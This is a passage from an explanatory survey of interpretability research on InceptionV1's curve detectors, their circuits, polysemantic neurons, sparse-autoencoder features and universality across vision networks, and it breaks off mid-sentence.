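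Photographs have no labels for radius or orientation, so for finer measurements the group drew curves of varying orientation and curvature, a method borrowed from experiments on biological neurons. Some of these plain arcs, with no clock, wheel or fur in them, activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The arcs that activated the neurons most strongly matched the feature visualizations in both orientation and curvature. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled made little difference.

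The neurons tolerate more rotation when the curve is tight, because an arc with a small radius turns through more directions within the same space, and a full circle includes all of them. A straight edge is a curve with infinite radius, and the neurons respond to it weakly and only within a narrow band of orientations.

That partial response suggested that the neurons might fire for anything with a line in the right direction, whether or not it bends. The group tested this with drawings of angles. The neurons responded when either side of the angle lined up with the preferred curve, and most strongly at the orientation where the whole angle came closest to that curve. When the group rounded off the corner in steps, the peak activation rose with each step. So the neurons do prefer curves, but they also respond, more weakly, to sharp corners.

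The group also described the curve neurons as fragile, because a barely visible change in a drawing can shift their response by several standard deviations. These jumps occur across thin wisps that run through the firing region in the plots of activation against orientation and curvature. Other families have the same problem, including the Gabor-like neurons in conv2d1. A smooth tuning curve thus describes the typical response, and the response to a particular image may be very different. The plots vary only two properties of a drawing, so some of the many other ways to change an image probably cause larger jumps.

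### Gaps and echoes

The ten neurons' preferred orientations are unevenly spaced, rather than falling every 36 degrees. When the group plotted the neurons' responses around a circle, there were two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, at orientations no neuron prefers. Part of the explanation is that mixed3b also contains double curve detectors, which respond to curves at two orientations and partly fill the gaps. In 2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found further curve features spread over several neurons, including some that fill gaps.

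Mixed3b is the third of four consecutive layers with curve neurons. Conv2d2 has small ones, some of which respond to several nested curves, which may be why later neurons tolerate different radii. The curve neurons in mixed3a look much like those in mixed3b. In mixed4a the distinction between shapes and objects begins to blur. For example, 4a:406 fires for upward-facing curves and for curves at two other angles. Its dataset examples show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it is better described as a detector of tilted circles.

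The curve neurons in conv2d2 and mixed3a have what the group called echoes. A neuron that prefers "(" also responds weakly to ")", 180 degrees away. The echoes are gone in mixed3b. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) offers an account of this kind of repetition. It analyzes the layer with blocks, small groups of directions treated as one unit, and finds a single block that covers all curve orientations as one connected region. Components within the block repeat at different rates as the curve rotates. One repeats every 180 degrees, so it encodes the tilt of a curve but not which way it faces.

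A simple sum illustrates how that could produce an echo. Suppose a neuron's response to a curve rotated by θ is

f(θ) = 0.5 · cos θ + cos 2θ.

Only the first term distinguishes a curve from its opposite. The response is 1.5 at θ = 0, −1 at 90 degrees, which the ReLU turns into 0, and 0.5 at 180 degrees, so there is a strong peak and a weaker one opposite it. With less of the second term, the weaker peak disappears. If the block analysis is right, orientation in this layer is continuous, and the gaps between the ten neurons come from which orientations they sample. But *Structuring Sparsity* is recent, and its block is a product of its method, just as the separate features were products of earlier methods.

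### How the weights build a curve

The circuit begins with the Gabor filters in conv2d0 and the complex Gabor detectors in conv2d1. These feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors for cleaner lines and small curves, which in turn feed into the curve neurons of mixed3b. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights from earlier neurons whose preferred line or curve runs along the shape it detects.

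The last step, from mixed3a to mixed3b, is the easiest to interpret. The expanded weights between an early curve detector in mixed3a and a curve neuron in mixed3b form a 5×5 grid. If both prefer "(", the large positive entries form a "(" shape, with small negative or zero entries around them. The later neuron is therefore excited when the early detector fires at each point along a longer curve. If the early detector prefers ")" instead, the entries along the curve are negative.

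As an invented example, suppose the curve passes through five positions in the grid. At each position, the weight is +1 from the matching early detector and −1 from the opposite one. The bias is −3.

- A long curve in the right orientation activates the matching detector at all five positions, and the neuron outputs 5 − 3 = 2.
- One small curve activates it at a single position. The sum is 1 − 3 = −2, and the output is 0.
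- A long curve facing the other way gives −5 − 3 = −8, and the output is again 0.
- A texture of small curves facing both ways gives 5 − 5 − 3 = −3, so the output is 0 here too.

The inhibitory weights probably also explain why the echoes disappear, without any further assumption. If the early "(" detectors respond to a ")" at a third of their normal strength, they contribute about +1.7 to the sum, while the early ")" detectors contribute −5, so the echo does not reach the output.

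When the two neurons prefer similar but slightly different orientations, the positive weights are often larger towards the end of the curve where the orientations agree. And if one compares the ten later neurons, the pattern of weights rotates with them. Write W(α, β, p) for the weight at position p from an early detector with orientation α to a later one with orientation β. Rotating everything by the same angle δ leaves the weight approximately unchanged:

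W(α + δ, β + δ, p rotated by δ) ≈ W(α, β, p).

Olah and colleagues call this an equivariant circuit. Someone who understands the connections for one curve neuron largely understands them for the other nine. The line and edge families in the earlier layers rotate in the same way, so the reduction in work grows with each layer, reaching about 50-fold for the whole circuit by one estimate.

The account covers the strong weights, but many of the smaller ones have no known role. Each curve neuron in the 5×5 branch, which includes 3b:379, has 5 × 5 × 256 = 6,400 expanded weights from mixed3a. A small weight may be negligible alone, but a few thousand together could have an effect, for example a weak response to a second stimulus. This is one reason the group also examined the neurons' responses directly.

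Curve neurons are also slightly excited by short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The group called this combing and had no clear favourite among its possible explanations. Perhaps it happens because real curves often have such lines, as clock faces and wheels do, or because the neurons also help to detect fur. The group also suggested that combing is a side effect of how the network distinguishes a single strong line from one stripe in a repeating pattern. Stripes parallel to the curve should lower the neuron's activation, but only up to a limit. One way to do this is to excite the curve neuron through a detector for perpendicular lines, and let parallel lines inhibit that detector. Once the detector's output reaches zero, more stripes can't lower the curve neuron's activation any further.

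*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar progression from lines to curves in at least one vision transformer, a quite different kind of network.

### The hand-built copy

If this account of the circuit is right, it should be possible to build curve detectors from it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) reported doing so in *Curve Circuits*. They called the work a cleanroom reimplementation, after the software practice of rewriting a program without looking at the original code. A small Python program followed the rules the group had worked out to set around 50,000 parameters for hundreds of neurons across five layers, from the first edge detectors to the final curve detectors. The program used no training and took no values from InceptionV1's weights.

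Choosing 50,000 weights one at a time would be impractical. The program can set them because rotational symmetry lets a rule such as "excite along the curve, inhibit the opposite orientation" fix the weights for every pair of orientations at once.

The researchers showed the same drawn curves to the original neurons and the copy, and the copy's responses approximated the originals' across a range of radii and orientations. The copy did worse with colours and textures, which largely don't affect the originals. So the hand-written weights recovered the detection of shape but missed at least some of what keeps the trained neurons reliable in photographs. The rest of InceptionV1 only receives the neurons' responses to photographs, so the match on drawings overstates how well the copy could replace the originals. The trained neurons' extra robustness may come partly from small weights that the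 researchers could not explain, though there is no direct evidence for this.

The hand-built copy doesn't by itself show that the trained network works the same way, because many different sets of weights could respond to drawn curves as the copy does. The evidence for that comes from reading the trained weights, and the copy shows that the method found there is good enough to detect curves. The two results together are much stronger than either alone. Without the copy, a critic could say that the group had picked out the weights that fitted an appealing explanation, and that the network detected curves by some other means.

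Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, uses the curve study as a representative example of how to explain a neural network. He draws on an account of explanation from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience, in which scientists break a mechanism into parts, work out what each part does, and sometimes rebuild it from what they have learned, a step called recomposition. In biology the rebuilt mechanism is usually a mathematical model or a simulation, but a hand-built network is the same kind of system as the trained one, so researchers can run the same tests on both.

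### Choosing which connections to keep

The hand-built copy covers one family of neurons, and for most circuits the evidence is a diagram with a few strong connections. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) asked what justifies choosing those few, and how much of a neuron's behaviour survives if the network keeps only the connections in the diagram. Their example was the car detector, which Olah and colleagues had explained by its connections from window, wheel and car-body detectors, leaving out all its other inputs.

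In a convolutional network, each arrow in a circuit diagram stands for a kernel, the small grid of weights from one channel to another. Hamblin and colleagues scored every kernel that leads to a chosen neuron, deleted all but the highest-scoring ones without retraining, and measured the correlation between the neuron's activations on 2,000 ImageNet photographs before and after the deletion. They did this for 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several networks, including InceptionV1, keeping from 99% to 0.1% of the kernels.

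Scores based on gradients, which estimate how much a kernel affects the chosen neuron, preserved its behaviour better than scores based on the size of the weights. A large weight several layers back hardly matters if it reaches the neuron only through a tiny one. Following the largest weights is therefore a problem when reading a deep circuit, although less so for a single step such as the one from mixed3a to mixed3b. The neurons also varied a great deal, and only some kept a high correlation with very few kernels, so it isn't safe to assume that every neuron has a small circuit just because the curve neurons have a tidy one. The random sample provides little evidence about the curve neurons in particular, and a high correlation over photographs can hide a failure on some rare kind of image.

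### Dogs facing left and right

Olah and colleagues' second main example, deeper in the network, is a four-layer circuit that detects dog heads. ImageNet's categories include over a hundred dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for dog heads and their parts. In this circuit, one set of neurons responds to heads facing left and a mirror-image set responds to heads facing right. The two pathways run in parallel for three layers and inhibit each other. Neurons in the final layer take excitatory input from both and respond to a dog's head facing either way.

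The mutual inhibition has an odd consequence. In an idealized version, let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same position:

L′ = max(0, L − R), R′ = max(0, R − L), head = L′ + R′.

The output is 1 if only one of the two is present and 0 if both are equally present, because they cancel. The inhibition in the trained network is only partial, but it acts in the same direction.

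This circuit uses the arrangement of a dog's head parts as well as their presence, although a network could detect dog heads much more simply by adding up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they occur. Neurons that detect a head together with a neck have positive weights for the head only on the side where it belongs. In the final step, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts are at the same point. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced this. They also noted that more direct connections skip the two pathways and link the parts of a head to the later detectors, so the network may use the simpler method as well.

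The evidence for all this is much thinner than for curves. It consists mainly of the weights and what the neurons they connect seem to detect, which is harder to be sure of in deeper layers. Olah's talk discussed 4b:409, which fires for photographs of dogs' heads. Based on the photographs alone, it could equally well detect snouts, with a large receptive field, or a special fur texture on the head. Its feature visualization combines snout, eyes and fur in a rough overall arrangement, which favours the head interpretation. The group could settle such questions for curves by drawing arcs, but doing the same for dogs takes a 3D model rendered from many angles, which Olah and colleagues proposed for the final, direction-independent neurons.

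The talk also reported one intervention, in which removing the neuron for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. This is good evidence that the network depends on the neuron, because removing it would have done little if it had merely fired alongside the features that matter. The experiment doesn't test the inhibition between the pathways or the way they combine at the end, which are what make the circuit interesting. Testing those would require editing those particular weights and predicting the effects beforehand. Olah and colleagues planned an article on the circuit that would include such edits, but the thread ended in 2021 without one.

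## Mixed neurons, and features that a neuron-by-neuron survey missed

The circuits in the previous section consist of neurons that each stand for one thing. A polysemantic neuron such as 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, doesn't fit into such a circuit diagram, because the single weight between two such neurons has to serve every pairing of their meanings, 25 if each has five. A reader can't tell from a large positive weight whether wheels support cars or whiskers support cats. Olah and colleagues still thought they could describe each meaning separately and reason to some extent about where it comes from. In 2020 the group hoped that someone would either find a way to "unfold" a network into one where every neuron has a single meaning, or train networks that have no mixed neurons.

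### A car feature among dog detectors

The group's main evidence on why mixed neurons exist is the car detector in mixed4c, which takes its input from window and wheel detectors. It passes its signal to several neurons in the next layer, mixed4d, that mostly detect dogs. One would expect mixed4d to have a car detector too, perhaps a better one.

The network had already separated cars from dogs in the mixed4c neuron, then mixed them one layer later. This counts against a simpler explanation for mixed neurons, that the network never learned to tell the two things apart. Nor did the network simply run out of room, because mixed4d has 528 neurons and mixed4c has 512. Olah and colleagues interpreted the mixing as superposition and conjectured that it lets the network save neurons for more important tasks. Their evidence is the weights of one feature between two layers, and they did not follow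 the car signal further to show how later neurons separate it from the dogs again.

An invented example shows that this is at least possible. Take four neurons, each of which outputs 1 for the head of one kind of dog: terrier, spaniel, poodle or hound. The layer also has to pass on whether there is a car, and it has no fifth neuron, so a car adds 0.5 to all four. The next layer can then compute

terrier = max(0, a₁ − 0.5),

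car = max(0, 0.5 · (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) − 0.5),

and the same for the other three dogs as for the terrier.

| What is at this position | Four activations | Terrier score | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Terrier and car | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Terrier and spaniel | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Five features fit into four neurons, and the next layer recovers each of them perfectly when it appears alone. When a terrier is in front of a car, the scores are too high, but the next layer still detects the right features. When two dogs are at the same position, it falsely detects a car. So superposition works only for features that rarely occur together, which is the condition Olah and colleagues gave for cars and dogs.

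The example also shows how a survey of single neurons can miss a feature. The images that activate the first neuron most strongly would all show terriers, with some cars among the weaker ones. Someone surveying the layer would record four dog detectors, perhaps noting that they are a bit impure, and no car detector.

A four-neuron layer can have at most four directions that are perpendicular to each other. The car direction has a cosine of 0.5 with each dog direction, so the next layer needs thresholds. In a real layer with 528 neurons, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√528, or 0.04, so they interfere much less. Olah and colleagues noted that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

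### How a sparse autoencoder picks features

If features are directions, the problem of the 25 connections has a solution in principle. Let W be the table of weights between two layers, d a feature's direction in the first and e a feature's direction in the second. The connection between the two features is

Σ d[i] · W[i, j] · e[j], summed over all pairs of neurons i and j.

Five features on each side then give 25 separate numbers that one can read. The hard part is finding the directions, and the 2020 group had no systematic way of doing that. Sparse autoencoders, which had already turned up interpretable features in language models, are an attempt to supply one. They describe the activations x at one image position as

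x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ,

where b is a constant offset, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. The strengths come from a single layer of weights followed by a ReLU, so they are never negative. There are usually several times as many features as neurons.

Training adjusts the directions and the weights to make a loss as small as possible. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write it in its general form, which with the most common penalty is

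loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x),

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term punishes errors in the reconstruction, and the second punishes the use of many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the researcher chooses it.

The four dog neurons show how this can uncover the car feature. If the autoencoder has only four features, one per neuron, it can reconstruct a car perfectly by using all four at 0.5, for a penalty of 2λ. If it has a fifth feature in the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), it can reconstruct the car with that feature alone, at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours the fifth feature, even without any labels for cars. The saving only occurs when a car appears, so a rare feature reduces the average penalty less than a common one. In the simplest model that Michaud and colleagues analyze, an autoencoder with N features finds the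 N most frequent ones and misses the rest.

### Early vision, done again with features

Liv Gorton used this method on the first five layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. She set the number of features at two to eight times the number of neurons, which gives the totals in the last column.

| Layer | Neurons covered | Multiple | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 |
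| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a (3×3 branch only) | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b (5×5 branch only) | 96 | 8 | 768 |

To save computation, Gorton trained the autoencoders on only one branch of each of the two inception modules, so they cover 544 of the 1,056 neurons in early vision. She expected each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best, but later found that many features spread across branches. This doesn't invalidate the features she found, but the autoencoders must have missed some.

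She trained on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions, such as plain background, produce small activations, so she picked positions with a probability proportional to the size of their activations. Training went through roughly 10 million distinct activations about 500 times, for a total of 5 billion. When calculating the penalty, she multiplied each feature's strength by the length of its direction. Without some rule like this, training could lower the penalty by making every strength smaller and every direction longer, with no gain in sparsity.

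The first of Gorton's three claims is that some interpretable features do not appear in any single neuron. The paper presents one from each layer. Feature 196 of conv2d1, for example, responds to a gradient in brightness. The neuron most involved in it, conv2d1:44, could not be classified in the 2020 catalogue. The autoencoder divides that neuron's activity among features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. In mixed3b, neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries with fur on one side. It appears to combine two features with the same orientation: a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

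To check such descriptions, Gorton made a feature visualization and looked at photographs from ten evenly spaced bands of activation between zero and the feature's maximum. Looking only at the strongest examples can make a mixed feature appear pure, as it would for the terrier neuron.

Gorton also tested her features with the drawn arcs that the original group had used on the ten curve-detector neurons of mixed3b. Some features responded almost exactly like the known neurons. Others preferred orientations between those of the known neurons, where no neuron responds well. These features also fired many standard deviations above their average, so their response to curves wasn't just a weak side effect.

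Third, she found that some polysemantic neurons separate into simpler features. Her best example is 3b:359, one of the double curve detectors. The three features with the largest weight on it were a curve detector for each of the two orientations and a feature that responded to both.

### Does the method find features or make them?

If 3b:359 really is two curve detectors sharing a neuron, a good method should return two single features, without the third, double feature. Gorton suspected that the autoencoder had not fully separated the two, and trained two more autoencoders with higher values of λ. With each increase, the maximum activation of the double feature fell and those of the two single features rose.

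A penalty on the sum of the strengths pulls all of them down to some extent. That effect alone would have shrunk the single features along with the double feature, but the single features grew. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that the first of three neurons is 3b:359, and that the two curves produce the activations (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). An autoencoder can describe the first curve with a double feature (1, 0, 0) and a correction (0, 1, 0), at a total strength of 2. Or it can use one feature that points along (1, 1, 0), at a strength of √2, about 1.41. The stronger the penalty, the more it favors the second description.

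The calculation also shows that the autoencoder can separate the two curves only because some other neuron responds differently to them. Without that difference, no value of λ would separate them. Gorton's test is therefore decent evidence that the layer as a whole represents the two orientations separately, even though 3b:359 mixes them. It is weaker evidence about which description is right, since a researcher who prefers the sparser answer can get it by raising λ. The test also involves only one neuron and three settings.

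The evidence also covers only what activates the features. Gorton didn't remove a feature and measure the effect on the network's output, or check whether neurons in mixed4a use the two single curves separately, so the features have less support than the ten neurons had after the original study's seven arguments. She called her paper "a very early report" and gave examples of what she thought was a general trend, without trying to establish it systematically. Nobody has sorted the 2,944 features into groups as the 2020 catalogue did with the neurons. It isn't known how many of them are uninterpretable, and the paper gives no total for the curve features.

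One reason to trust the method does not depend on λ. The autoencoder was trained without any information about curves, yet it returned features that closely match the neurons the original group had studied by hand. An autoencoder that produced arbitrary patterns would have been unlikely to produce such matches.

### The later layers

In a 2024 blog post that its title calls preliminary, Gorton went on to study mixed5b, the layer whose pictures had made the least sense in 2017. According to Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), Gorton found interpretable features behind polysemantic neurons in mixed5b and a circuit connecting mixed5a to mixed5b.

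Bozoukov trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often end up with many dead features, which almost never activate, and he wanted to avoid this in layers where he expected a lot of superposition. He therefore used a variant that drops the sparsity penalty and instead keeps the 32 strongest features at each position, setting the others to zero. He also made the weights that read a feature the same as the weights that write it. He trained on whole layers rather than branches, with 16 features per neuron (8,192 for mixed4b). From each photograph he took the ten positions with the largest activations, for about a billion activations per layer.

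Many of his examples concern animals. In mixed4b, he found features for animals in a particular pose or on a particular side of the picture. In mixed4c, some features are like these and others respond to animals in general. In the next two layers, they become specific to kinds of dog. He also traced a small circuit in which two mixed4b features, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right, feed a mixed4c feature that responds to either. That feature feeds three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs.

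The first step has the same pattern as the dog-head circuit of 2020. A second case found with a different method would be useful, but the evidence for this one is weak. To find a connection, Bozoukov deletes the activations most closely related to a feature, looks for the activations in the next layer that change most, and picks the feature whose direction is nearest to them. Each of these matches is approximate, and he describes the middle feature both as a detector of animal faces and as a detector of animals near the bottom of the image. Like Gorton, he chose examples and did not attempt a full classification.

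### One curve family or many curve features

A larger autoencoder may find more curve features than a smaller one, and because orientation varies continuously, there may be no right number. Michaud and colleagues studied this problem on artificial data in which every activation is a point on a circle. An autoencoder can cover the circle with a few features, but adding more lowers the loss slightly because each feature can then cover a narrower range.

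The reason is the penalty on total feature strength. Take features spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with an angle s between neighbours. Describing a point on the circle halfway between two neighbours exactly takes both of them, at a total strength of 1/cos(s/2). That is 1.41 with 4 features, 1.08 with 8, and 1.01 with 24. A point that coincides with a feature always needs a strength of 1, so adding features keeps lowering the penalty, though by less and less. An autoencoder that behaved this way on InceptionV1 would cut the curve family into as many slices as its size allowed, and might use up features that could have represented something rarer.

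It is unclear whether this happens in practice. Michaud and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features on all of mixed3b, and a meaningful fraction of the features pointed in almost the same direction as another one. Slicing would produce this, but so could plain duplicates, which the penalty hardly discourages, since two identical features at strength 0.5 are penalized the same as one at strength 1. They saw fewer such close neighbours in the language-model autoencoders they examined, although those used a different training method. They also tested artificial data in which the signal varied in strength as well as in position on the circle, which they consider more realistic. There the autoencoders stopped at about four features and gained little from more. This is probably the best argument that slicing isn't a serious problem.

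In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues argue instead that the many curve features are an artifact of the autoencoder, and that the single block they found for all orientations is closer to what the network represents. Their penalty counts active blocks and lets the coordinates within each one vary freely, so splitting a continuous property into separate features doesn't lower the penalty. On artificial data built from known curved shapes, their block methods recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

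For InceptionV1, they gave the block 16 dimensions and showed the network drawn curves at every orientation. The patterns that repeat once, twice and three times per turn account for about 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance in the block's response. Any smooth response can be broken down into such patterns, so they also ran a control. They kept the once-per-turn part of the layer's signal, replaced the rest with random noise of the same total size, and passed the result through the same block. The patterns that repeat twice and three times per turn then accounted for only about 0.04% of the variance each, so the ones in the real signal aren't a product of noise or of the block.

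The control doesn't distinguish a continuous representation from a family of separate detectors. Neurons with narrow tuning curves also produce patterns that repeat two and three times per turn, because a narrow peak can't be made from a single slow wave. And if the tuning curves overlap, as those of the ten neurons do, the activations trace a closed loop when a curve rotates. To some extent, "ten detectors with gaps" and "one continuous family" describe the same activations. How later layers use the signal could separate the two descriptions, for example whether neurons in mixed4a respond to orientation as a smooth quantity or depend on a few particular angles. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues describe their analysis of InceptionV1 as purely statistical, and they did experiments that change activations only on an image generator.

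Much of this work comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata, who led the original curve study, is also an author of *Structuring Sparsity*. Users of autoencoders usually assume separate directions, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theory of when an autoencoder can capture a continuous family. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* argues that no single feature covers a whole curved shape, but a group of features can be enough to reconstruct it. On that view, Gorton's curve features and the ten neurons are partial measurements of one thing rather than artifacts.

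### What a count of neurons leaves out

This later work contradicts very little of what the original group found about the ten neurons. They do detect curves, and the autoencoder found them again. But the assumption that these ten, with a few double curve detectors, made up the whole family was wrong. The gaps that *Curve detectors* plotted in 2020 were partly a result of counting neurons rather than features, though they had looked like a peculiarity of the network.

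None of the seven arguments for the curve detectors could have revealed this. Each concerns whether a particular neuron detects curves, so a feature spread over five neurons would not be considered. The rotated photographs had the same limitation, because the group chose them for activating one of the known neurons. Drawn arcs cover every orientation and exposed the gaps, but they couldn't show which combination of neurons, if any, filled them.

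The missed curve features also leave the circuit incomplete. The weights from mixed3a to the ten curve neurons may be exactly as described, but circle and spiral neurons in later layers can also draw on curve features spread across several neurons, and a diagram of ten neurons omits those connections. If the account of the best-studied family in the network was incomplete, the accounts of neuron groups that received a few minutes' attention each are probably incomplete too.

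Olah estimated that the group understood about 80% of early vision, measured as a share of neurons. If the layers represent more features than they have neurons, the share of features understood could be much lower. Autoencoders can't determine the total number of features, because the researcher chooses how many features an autoencoder will have before training it.

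## Which features recur in other convolutional networks

Olah and colleagues defined universality as the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." In 2020 this was uncontroversial for the first layer, with its Gabor filters. Researchers disagreed about how far the resemblance continues into later layers, and whether it extends from the neurons to the weights between them.

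The InceptionV1 catalogue is more useful if its features recur in other networks. If universality held in its strongest form, the catalogue would be the first draft of a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could use to identify neurons in any vision network. If universality were mostly false, the catalogue would describe only one old network, and researchers would do better to study a few important ones. Olah and colleagues also considered intermediate cases, in which some findings transfer and researchers have to work out the rest for each model.

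### What would count as the same feature

The easiest evidence to collect is correlation. Researchers run the same photographs through two networks and look for pairs of neurons that respond to the same ones. Olah and colleagues thought this evidence was insufficient, because a fur texture detector and a dog body detector would correlate strongly while detecting different things.

If two neurons have the same tuning, meaning they respond in the same way as a researcher rotates a drawn curve or swaps a dog for a patch of fur, they are much less likely to be detecting different features that occur together. But the researcher has to know what to vary, so this comparison only works for features that somebody has already understood in at least one network.

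Matching weights are stronger evidence than matching tuning, since two neurons can have the same tuning but compute it differently. To establish that circuits are universal, Olah and colleagues wanted to find matching features in several consecutive layers of several models, connected by the same pattern of weights in each model. They had not done this in 2020.

### High-low frequency detectors

High-low frequency detectors come closest to that standard. Neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in animals, but high-low frequency detectors were a surprise when the group catalogued mixed3a and found fifteen of them.

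Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that the photographs that activate these neurons most strongly often show a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the head feathers of a hummingbird or the latticework of a microphone. But the neurons also fire where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, and at some changes in texture that are not the edge of any object. Schubert and colleagues also drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied both the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded best to a limited range of angles, and the family covered the full circle.

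The weights from conv2d2 suggest that these detectors get their preferred angle differently from curve detectors, which get it from earlier neurons that already have one. Most of the strong weights into mixed3a:110 come from two groups of conv2d2 neurons. One group excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The same two groups supply all the other detectors, in different spatial arrangements. One group seems to respond to fine texture in general, and the other to coarse or smooth patterns.

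To check that the groups were real, Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table by a few simple patterns:

weight[in, p, out] ≈ high[in] · a[p, out] + low[in] · b[p, out].

Here *p* is a position under the filter. The lists *high* and *low* each contain one non-negative number per conv2d2 neuron, and every detector uses the same two lists. Only the spatial patterns *a* and *b*, which can be negative, differ between detectors. The researchers did this for six detectors, which have 6 × 9 × 192 = 10,368 expanded weights from conv2d2. The factors contain 2 × 192 + 2 × 6 × 9 = 492 numbers. Schubert and colleagues published no measure of how closely the factors reproduce the expanded weights.

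They did test what the two factors respond to. They drew textures of a single frequency at many rotations, and the factors mostly ignored the rotation. The "high" factor responded to fine textures and the "low" factor to coarse ones. The spatial patterns were close to mirror images of each other, so that wherever one factor excites a detector, the other inhibits it. For a detector that wants fine texture on the left, a simplified version is

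response = max(0, (H_left − H_right) + (L_right − L_left)),

where H and L are the strengths of the two factors on each side. A feather in front of a blur gives 1 + 1 = 2. Gravel that fills the whole receptive field has equal H on both sides and gives 0, as does a uniform blur. The mirror image of the feather gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0.

The scheme doesn't cover the weights from the neuron conv2d2:181 to mixed3a:70, which look like those from any other source of fine texture. Because conv2d2:181 already detects a contrast in texture, one would expect a detector with the matching angle to use it along the dividing line.

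Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from the high-low frequency detectors, eight take part in detecting boundaries.

### The same family elsewhere

Schubert and colleagues then looked for the family in other networks. The table lists what they showed for each.

| Network | Layer | Depth | Matching neurons | The two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% | yes | yes |
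| AlexNet | second convolutional layer | 29% | yes | yes |
| ResNetV2-50 | second block | 29% | yes | yes |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% | yes | not shown |
| InceptionV3 | Conv2d_4a | not given | not shown | yes |
| AlexNet, trained on scenes | not given | not given | three candidates | not shown |

The matches are single neurons, not combinations of neurons chosen to resemble the InceptionV1 detectors, and in each network they form a family that covers all angles. Repeating the factorization on AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 produced two factors each time, one that looked like generic fine texture and one that looked like generic coarse texture.

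In InceptionV1, the expanded weights from conv2d2 to mixed3a are already a product of two smaller tables, which resembles the structure the factorization looks for. Schubert and colleagues thought this might partly explain why the factors came out so cleanly. The bottleneck in that branch has 96 channels, so it can't by itself force the weights into two patterns. Similar factors also appeared in the other networks, which is stronger evidence because no such bottleneck lies between the two layers compared.

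Depth, measured as a layer's index divided by the number of layers, is too coarse in AlexNet to show close agreement with InceptionV1. AlexNet's 29% fits the second of seven layers, and the neighbouring layers would then be at 14% and 43%. The second layer is therefore about as close as AlexNet could come to the family's position near a third of the way into InceptionV1. The figures do support the claim that the family forms early rather than at random depths.

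The evidence on tuning in the other networks consists of feature visualizations. The researchers measured responses to drawn stimuli in InceptionV1 but didn't publish such measurements for the other networks. The case for matching weights is therefore better documented than the case for matching tuning.

Most of the networks also learned from the same photographs. The exception is the AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of pictures of scenes, and its three candidates are only approximate matches. Schubert and colleagues acknowledged that one could invent a training set in which the detectors would never form, but they expected them to form with most practical training sets. That seems plausible, since a camera that focuses on one thing blurs others, including in photographs of rooms and streets.

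### Curves, and a comparison that never came out

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, in addition to the published examples from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw "a couple" of low-level features form in networks trained on scenes, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch. Even combing, an unusual weak response of curve detectors to short lines at right angles to the curve, appeared in other networks.

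All of this evidence came from looking for known InceptionV1 families in other networks and finding them. Nobody published a list of the families that the group had looked for and failed to find. Partly for this reason, Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal, explaining that they had not yet put enough work into comparing networks. They left open whether the apparent universality of a few low-level features was the rule or an exception.

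The group planned three publications on curve detectors, covering the neurons' behaviour, their circuit and how the family compares across models. The first two appeared in 2020 and 2021, but the third is not among the thread's nine articles. The thread's fullest comparison of a single family across models is therefore the section on other networks in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*.

### Similar pictures, different tolerances

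A feature visualization shows an image that strongly activates a neuron, but two neurons with the same optimal image can differ in which other images activate them. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a simple cell, which behaves like a Gabor filter, and a complex cell, which tolerates shifts in position. Optimizing an image for either cell usually produces the same patch of stripes, because even the complex cell responds slightly more strongly to stripes in one position.

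Their method looks for a set of images that all activate a neuron strongly but differ from one another as much as possible. For a batch of images x₁ to xₙ, it maximizes

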